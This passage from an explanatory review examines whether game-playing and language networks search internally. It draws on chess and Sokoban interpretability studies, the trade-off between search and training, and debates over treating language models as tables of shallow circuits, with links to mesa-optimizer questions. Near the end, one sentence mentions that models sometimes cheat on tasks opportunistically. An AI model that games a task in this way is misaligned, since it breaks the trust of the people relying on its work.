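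They also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same. Networks with two or four layers solved at most about half of the puzzles, while those with eight, 16 or 32 solved about 80%. Going beyond 16 layers brought no improvement. Playing well therefore seems to require a certain number of sequential steps as well as enough storage.

### Unfamiliar boards

A network can do well on new positions from ordinary games and still depend on features that all those games share. Chess960 shuffles the starting order of the pieces on the back row, which makes memorised openings useless. The smallest of the three networks had a Lichess rating of 2054 in ordinary chess but 1539 in Chess960.

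Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's best move directly. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. But on Lichess it had almost the same rating in both games, 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches in the same way from any starting position, whereas people also rely on familiar patterns. If so, the network's human opponents also played worse in Chess960.

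In the chess variant Horde, one side has 36 pawns and no king, and the other wins by capturing them all. The network made legal moves 96% of the time and won 107 of 500 games, but it finished last in its tournament. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90% of its moves were legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's choice. Its knowledge of how pieces move carried over to unfamiliar boards much better than its knowledge of which moves are good, though ordinary chess doesn't require this kind of transfer because its rules don't change.

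### One pass per move

Strong play does not require the one-move comparison in the DeepMind program. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 191 million parameters that picks a move after running once. The network treats each square as a separate unit and takes account of how chess pieces move. They rated it at 2374 on a scale that fixes the largest DeepMind network at 2299, and it needs about one fifty-sixth of that network's computation per move. When it evaluated every legal move, its rating rose to 2466, about level with AlphaZero's 2470 with search, though the two ratings come from different tournaments.

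Ruoss and colleagues had found it much harder to train a network to output the move directly. Even with the same number of training examples, such a network rated about 250 points below one that predicted values. They suspected the training label was the cause, because a single best move carries no information about the alternatives. Monroe and colleagues trained their network to predict how often a search had explored each move, a label that includes that information.

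A single pass works less well when a win takes longer. Miłosz and colleagues tested this network on positions with a forced checkmate.

| Moves to checkmate | Solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

Longer solutions require more correct moves in a row, which explains some of the decline. But if the last four moves of a mate in five are about as hard as an ordinary mate in four, the network finds the first move only about 75% of the time (0.580/0.772). For a mate in two, the same calculation gives 99%.

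### Learning from a search

Both groups trained their networks on the results of searches. Stockfish labelled the DeepMind data, and the training games for *Chessformer* came from an earlier network that searched 600 positions before each move. The results show that a network can play well without a search program at run time, but they do not show that training could have found such a policy without those earlier searches.

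Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve the *Chessformer* network without further search. The network played against itself, choosing each move in a single pass, and training adjusted it according to how each move changed its estimated chance of winning. The best version gained about 17 points, with a margin of error of 8, but the researchers warn that picking the best of many versions exaggerates the gain. Because the network had already learned from search, the experiment didn't test how far training without search could get from scratch.

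One comparison also casts doubt on puzzles as a measure of playing strength. Extra training on puzzles alone raised the network's puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points.

None of these programs runs a tree search during play, but something like a search could still happen inside the network. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) presents a chess network meant to plan ahead internally, without calling a search program.

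### The same network with and without search

Comparing different players mixes the effect of search with differences in training. Running one network both ways avoids this.

The largest gap between playing strength with and without search comes from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes its training loop. The program played against itself, choosing moves with a tree search guided by its network, and training then adjusted the network to predict those moves and the winner of each game. The improved network made the next round of searches stronger. After 40 days of training, the program with search had a rating of 5,185 at five seconds per move. The network alone, playing whichever move it considered most likely, had a rating of 3,055.

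The table lists this result with three for chess. Ratings are comparable only within a row. The last column gives the expected score for the network without search in a match against the same network with search, calculated from the rating gap.

| Network | Alone | With search | Expected score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 0.0005% |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1777 | 2470 | 1.8% |
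| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2858 | 3.7% |
| ChessLFM | 1687 | 2001 | 14% |

The AlphaZero and Leela results come from Ruoss and colleagues, who allowed 400 simulations per move. The result for ChessLFM, a 2026 chess network, comes from *CHSM8*, where search takes about 30 times as long per move as the network alone. *AlphaDDA* varied the number of simulations while keeping the network's weights fixed, and found that more simulations made AlphaZero stronger in every game tested.

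Search clearly improves a given network, but that doesn't establish a limit for reactive policies in general. A network that loses badly to the same network with search can still beat a less well-trained network that searches. AlphaGo Zero's network alone rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the searching program that beat the European champion in 2015. The networks in *CHSM8* use one pass per move and play about as well as ChessLFM with search, or slightly better.

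### How much training replaces how much search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much training it takes to make up for less search in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and try to connect opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, then tested a selection of the 9 × 9 agents with searches of between one and 512 nodes, where each node is a position that the network evaluates.

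He found that ten times as much computation in training could replace about 15 times as much computation during play, with no loss of strength. The exchange continues until the search has only one node, which in effect leaves the network alone. If training grows by a factor of *k*, computation during play can therefore shrink by a factor of about

$$k^{\log_{10}15}\approx k^{1.18}.$$

Doubling the training cuts the search needed for the same performance by a factor of about 2.3. Going from 64 nodes to one takes about 34 times as much training, and going from 512 nodes to one takes about 200 times as much. These figures assume the compute per node stays the same. In practice, a small network eventually stops improving, so some of the extra training has to go into a larger network, which uses more compute per node.

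Whether it is worth training more to search less depends on how often the agent will play. One of Jones's smaller networks uses about 4.12 million operations per node, according to *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). A 64-node search therefore takes about 264 million operations per move, and ten times as much training reduces this to about 18 million. If the original training took 10^15 operations, the extra training takes 9 × 10^15, which the shorter searches save after about 37 million moves. Jones explains the difference by noting that a search has to improve play in only one position, whereas training has to improve it across all the positions the agent might meet.

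His results also allow a comparison with the growth of a table. Each increase in board size, for example from 8 × 8 to 9 × 9, multiplied the training needed for perfect play by about seven. That increase adds 17 cells, each of which can be empty or hold either player's piece, so the number of arrangements grows by a factor of 3^17, or about 129 million. The cost of training still grows exponentially, but far more slowly than a table would. (The agents in this measurement used a 64-node search.)

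The exchange rate may not apply to other games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that extra training computation brought much smaller gains in Connect Four and Pentago than in Jones's Hex data, perhaps because of the games or the design of the networks. Jones's Hex boards were also small enough that his best agents matched a program that plays perfectly, even on the largest board.

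### Language models with and without written reasoning

A language model runs its network once for each token it writes. Many recent models can write a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, and users can often switch this off. Researchers can then test the same weights with and without the reasoning, just as they can test a board-game network with and without search.

*BANGLAPLAN* (October 2026) tests models on planning problems written in Bangla. About 26% of the problems have no solution, and the correct answer to these is "infeasible". Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, answered 30.9% of all the problems correctly without written reasoning and 80.3% with it. The lower figure overstates how well the model plans without reasoning, because it answered "infeasible" to 47% of the problems, and just over half of its correct answers were of this kind. On problems that had a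 solution, written reasoning raised its accuracy from 19.5% to 76.9%. Adding written reasoning helped more than using a larger model. The best result with reasoning was 98.7%, from GPT-6.1 Sol.

Older models also did badly without written reasoning. *LexiCon* (2025) tested DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Pro and GPT-4.1 on planning problems with one added constraint. The highest share of valid plans in any of the five settings was 26%, and no model solved any problems in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. In the blocks world, the best model found a valid plan 16% of the time.

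Chapman's program Blockhead could stack blocks without planning ahead. *LexiCon*'s problems have added constraints, but it is still possible for one reactive system to fail where another would succeed. The models tested in *LexiCon* also had to write the entire plan, while Blockhead chose one action at a time and could look at the blocks again after each move.

The benefit of written reasoning does not have to come from search either. Writing gives a model more steps of computation and somewhere to keep intermediate results. Both would help it add a long list of numbers by Levesque's method, which involves no search. But in some tests the reasoning is clearly meant to be a search. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), for example, instructs models to "enumerate candidates, check them" and stop once they have the answer.

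In chess, written reasoning has no clear advantage over a specialised network. In April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported no known language model that had reached competition level by reasoning in words. By October, *CHSM8* had reported a rating of 2354 for QUEEN, a language model which does. The same paper gives a rating of 2403 for DeepMind's smallest network, which has nine million parameters and writes out no steps. That network learned from 15.3 billion labelled chess moves, and a language model facing an unfamiliar planning problem has no comparable training data.

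## Evidence from inside trained networks

A network that picks a good chess move without calling a search program may have recalled a stored response, applied a general rule, or searched internally. All three could produce the same move, so researchers have examined what several networks compute before choosing one.

### Reading a network's activity and changing it

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a long list of numbers called *activations*. *Probing* tests whether these numbers contain a particular piece of information, such as which way a box will move twenty steps later. Researchers record the activations on many inputs, then train a very simple model, the probe, to predict that information from them. If the probe does much better than one trained on the raw input, the network must have done much of the processing needed to extract the information.

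A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so researchers test for use by *intervening*. They delete or overwrite some activations while the network runs and check whether its output changes as expected. In *activation patching*, they replace activations with ones from a run on a slightly different input.

### The next move but one in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network from Leela Chess Zero without its tree search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can look for information about a move in the activations for the squares it involves. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, Jenner and colleagues kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a smaller, weaker version did not, because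 simple pattern rules are less likely to solve these.

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives mate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn as a move. If the network looks ahead, it should have information about h4 before it chooses the knight move.

For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a corrupted board with one small change that altered the network's choice of move but had little effect on the weaker network. They used a version of Leela that sees only the current board, so they didn't have to invent a game history for the corrupted one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) also used such a version. Jenner and colleagues then ran the network on the original board, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the corrupted board.

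In layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The comparison was with the 61 squares that were neither the corrupted square nor the destination of the first or third move. The largest effect among them in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would lower a probability of 50% only to 37%.

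They also found part of the route this information takes. An *attention head* is a component of a transformer that moves information between positions, which here are squares. One head in layer 12 often moves information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting this connection, one of about 1.5 million, to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero had a much smaller effect.

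Another 78 of the network's 360 heads connect squares in the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of its destination square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. This suggests that the network uses information about what the piece could do from that square. A probe identified the third move's destination in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

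These experiments show that the network looks ahead to the player's own next move, two turns away, in positions chosen because they seemed to require looking ahead. Many of the puzzles involve sacrifices. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before the selection, and the effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

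*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors override look-ahead in a chess network. If a network can compute a good continuation and still play something else, finding look-ahead inside it doesn't show how much of its play depends on looking ahead.

### Plans in a network that pushes boxes

The Leela network learned from the results of an earlier version's searches, which may have helped it learn to look ahead. Researchers have also found internal plans in a network that wasn't trained on search results. This network plays Sokoban, in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

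In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a design called DRC and trained it on Sokoban using only rewards, without a model of the game. The version researchers usually study has three layers and runs them three times before each move. Its activations form grids that match the board, and it carries them from one move to the next.

The network solves more levels if it gets extra *thinking steps*, during which it repeatedly receives the same position and the game ignores its moves. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that six thinking steps at the start raised the network's success rate by 4.7%. With more than 16, the success rate fell slightly below its peak.

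The benefit of extra time suggests planning, but other processes might also improve with time. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore count an agent as planning only if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

One set of probes was trained to predict, for each square, which way the next box to leave it would go, if any did. Another set predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square. Each probe had only 160 parameters and took the activations for a single square as input. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate during five thinking steps.

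To test whether these routes affected play, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They changed the network's activations to represent "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route. In the control runs, they used vectors from untrained probes.

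| Layer changed | Agent takes long route | Control | Box takes long route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The controls varied widely from run to run, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the trained probes did better in every layer.

Those levels were simple and handmade, but Taufeeque and colleagues used hard levels and found that a probe could predict the direction of box pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing the activations sent a box in the intended new direction 49.3% of the time. It often failed when the new direction would have left the box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them, the rate rose to 82.5%. A probe for the agent's own path also predicted fairly well, but changing the activations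 it read altered the agent's direction as intended only 7.1% of the time, a difference that probe accuracy alone would not have shown.

The network also learned to gain extra computation time by sometimes walking in circles before a push it can't undo. Its plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times. When Taufeeque and colleagues penalized waiting less than walking, the network replaced some of the circling with waiting, but the total number of steps for the two stayed the same.

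### From a plan to a search

Finding a plan represented inside a network is weaker evidence of search than it may seem. Imagine a chess table whose entries contain whole winning lines instead of single moves. A probe could read the third move from an entry, and changing the entry could change what the program plays, even though the program only looks up entries.

To show that a network searches, researchers would need to find at least two candidates inside it, a prediction of where each leads, and a comparison that decides between them. Finding a future move inside the network meets none of these conditions by itself. A strong test would be to change the predicted result of one candidate and see whether the network switches to the other.

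Jenner and colleagues found some evidence of prediction in the chess network when they blocked information about what a piece could do after the third move. But they followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. Their results therefore support only part of Hubinger and colleagues' guess that a strong chess network would have to learn something like a tree search.

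The Sokoban evidence goes further, though researchers have interpreted it in different ways. Bush and colleagues saw routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. When a route turned out to be blocked, another replaced it. They wrote that this closely resembled a parallel search from both ends, but they based this comparison on examples.

Taufeeque and colleagues also saw the network revise its plans. In one level, the probe first showed a box going down and right, then a different route. But they found no sign that the network held two plans at once or estimated how good each plan was. The benefit of thinking time also didn't track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search explicitly.

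A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the same network's weights. The network has 96 grids of activations, called channels, and 59 of them represent future paths. For example, a high value on a square in a "right" channel may mean that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what these 59 channels had carried over from earlier steps reduced the success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain this difference, because erasing 37 of them at random still reduced the success rate by 41.3%.

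The network builds its plan using small filters that it applies in the same way to every square:

1. Some filters mark squares next to the boxes, the agent and the targets, which starts short pieces of path.
2. Others extend each piece by one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. The filters for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue.
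3. Obstacles produce negative values. The extension filters carry these back along the path and erase its last few squares, so that another route can grow.
4. When pieces of path conflict, the stronger ones suppress the weaker ones.

This comes much closer to search. Several partial plans compete, and the filters contain part of a model of how boxes move. Whether this process fully qualifies as search depends on whether a path's strength reflects how good its outcome is. Obstacles weaken the paths that lead to them, which is a crude evaluation. But the two Sokoban teams found no separate estimate of each plan's value, and Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires an objective represented inside the network.

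But the process isn't a stored list of familiar boards. The network trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level when the researchers made the extension filters 1.4 times stronger. They also found similar channels and filters in four other networks they trained separately.

### Collections of narrow rules

The evidence from other tasks is quite different. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". It classifies individual neurons by the problems that activate them and the answers they promote. For instance, one neuron in layer 30 responds to results between 4 and 6 and to results that fit a certain digit pattern, and it most strongly promotes the answers "5", "005" and "05".

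Rules like this can together produce an exact answer that none of them could produce alone. Suppose one neuron raises the score of every answer from 340 to 349, and another raises the score of every answer that ends in 7. The answer 347 gets both increases, so it scores highest. This method doesn't carry digits from one column to the next, as Levesque's pamphlet does, but it doesn't have a separate entry for each sum either.

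*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* reports a similar finding about an eight-layer transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello. The network receives only the list of moves so far, so it has to compute who holds each square, and simple probes can read this from its activations almost perfectly. The network seems to compute it with many independent rules, each for a small part of the board. For example, one rule might be that if a player has just played A4 and already holds C4, an opposing disc on B4 changes colour.

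The researchers couldn't rule out that the network had also learned one compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it had learned only the rules. One commenter thought this might be close to the best a network of that design could do. The discussion also included a suggestion to look for *grokking*, in which a network that has memorised its training data switches to a general method after much more training.

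A person can add two numbers or list the legal moves on a board without searching through possible futures, so it is unsurprising that these networks don't search either. The results are therefore little help in understanding how networks solve chess puzzles or Sokoban. Researchers chose chess puzzles and Sokoban because players who don't look ahead do badly at them, so finding look-ahead there is no evidence that networks use it when they complete a sentence.

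The networks also differ in design. DRC applies the same filters repeatedly, so it can learn one rule for extending a path and reuse it at every step. A standard transformer has different weights in each layer, so it needs a separate copy of the rule in each layer that uses it. Hubinger and colleagues draw the same contrast between a program with a loop and a circuit that needs new gates for every pass. Repetition may not be essential for planning, though, because Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network with a standard, non-recurrent design.

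Each method could also have missed something. A probe finds only what researchers think to look for, in a form that a simple model can read. The failure to find values for competing Sokoban plans is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't compute them. Classifying neurons one at a time can miss what they do together. For example, a Sokoban filter that extends a path to the right encodes only the narrow rule that a box moving right on one square will probably keep moving right on the next. Someone who catalogued these filters individually might well have called them a bag of heuristics, because the plan appears only when the filters run repeatedly.

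Narrow rules and search are therefore compatible. *The Heuristics Hypothesis* defends the view that networks consist of heuristics, which it defines as simple, local functions learned from the training data. On this view, later layers use the outputs of heuristics in earlier ones. The paper accepts that language models may still be doing some form of search.

### Language models as tables of circuits

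*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a post from March 2026, applies the idea of many small rules to language models as a whole. It belongs to the debate Garrabrant began about whether agent-like behaviour requires agent-like structure. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* page describes such structure as usually involving some search procedure. The post starts from the observation that the AI systems of 2026 don't seem to be ruthless optimizers, although its author would have predicted in 2019 that systems this capable would be.

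The proposed explanation is that a language model contains a huge number of small circuits, each able to carry out only a limited number of sequential steps. The model computes them *in superposition*, meaning that they share neurons. A quick, shallow process picks the circuits for the current problem, and each circuit's output is in a form that other circuits can use.

The post's evidence is indirect. Part of it is an estimate of how many steps a model can carry out in sequence. GPT-3's activations are 12,288 numbers wide, so each matrix multiplication takes 13 or 14 steps if the additions happen in pairs (log₂ 12,288 ≈ 13.6), and the number of layers is fixed. The rest comes from how models behave. They often seem to try one strategy after another without learning much from the details of a failure, and when they cheat on a task, the cheating looks opportunistic rather than part of a larger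 plan. None of this evidence comes from inspecting circuits, and a model that searched poorly could behave in much the same way.

*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) makes a claim only about performance. It predicts that a model will succeed at a task if it has trained on similar enough tasks and fail otherwise, so a small change to the rules of chess should hurt a model's play more than a person's. A network that searches could also fit this prediction, if the search it had learned worked only on familiar tasks.

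Several people who replied to the March post accepted its description but not its conclusions. David Mannheim pointed out that people also rely mostly on shallow heuristics and have limited short-term memory. Another reply was that shallow circuits, like logic gates, can be combined into almost any program. One commenter expected the circuits to be even shorter than the post suggests, with each one's output determining which runs next. The commenter thought a large enough structure of this kind could be "very agentic". The path filters in the Sokoban network are a small example of simple parts producing planning.

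Much of the disagreement was about memory. The post's author argued that a model must pass on its intermediate results one token at a time, at about ten bits per token, which would make a general search very awkward. Others replied that this leaves out attention, which lets a model read internal activations from earlier positions as well as the tokens. The number of layers limits how much a model can pass on this way, but the amount is still far more than ten bits. The author also conceded that long written reasoning allows many more sequential steps, which might make the whole argument moot.

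The objection most relevant to the lookup-table comparison comes from a commenter who argues that the post overestimates how many circuits fit into a network, because the limit is the number of weights needed to specify the circuits rather than the number of neurons that hold their results. *Block structured computation in superposition* gives a construction that illustrates this limit, in which a network slightly wider than *D* can hold *D*²/*d*² small circuits of width *d*. With *D* = 12,288 and *d* = 16, that is 589,824 circuits, compared with the 768 that would fit side by side. But each circuit needs 16² = 256 weights per layer, so together they need about 151 million, which is all the weights in a layer of width 12,288.

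The March post includes a very speculative guess that a trillion-parameter model contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits, and that thorough safety training could check nearly all of them. At 16 bits per parameter, such a model holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits, or about 0.016 bits for each of a quadrillion circuits. If the model had anywhere near a quadrillion circuits, almost all of them would have to consist of parts shared with others.

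Unlike a pure table, such a collection has parts that many inputs share. Changing one entry in a pure table leaves the others as they were, but changing a rule for answers ending in 7 affects a tenth of all additions. A hundred rules that can each be on or off have 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations, and the combinations don't have to be stored.

The author worries in a footnote that a network may have too few circuits, because their number grows only polynomially with the network's size while the number of possible histories in the world grows exponentially. That would be a problem if each history needed its own circuit, but many histories can share circuits, just as all lists of numbers use the same few entries in Levesque's pamphlet.
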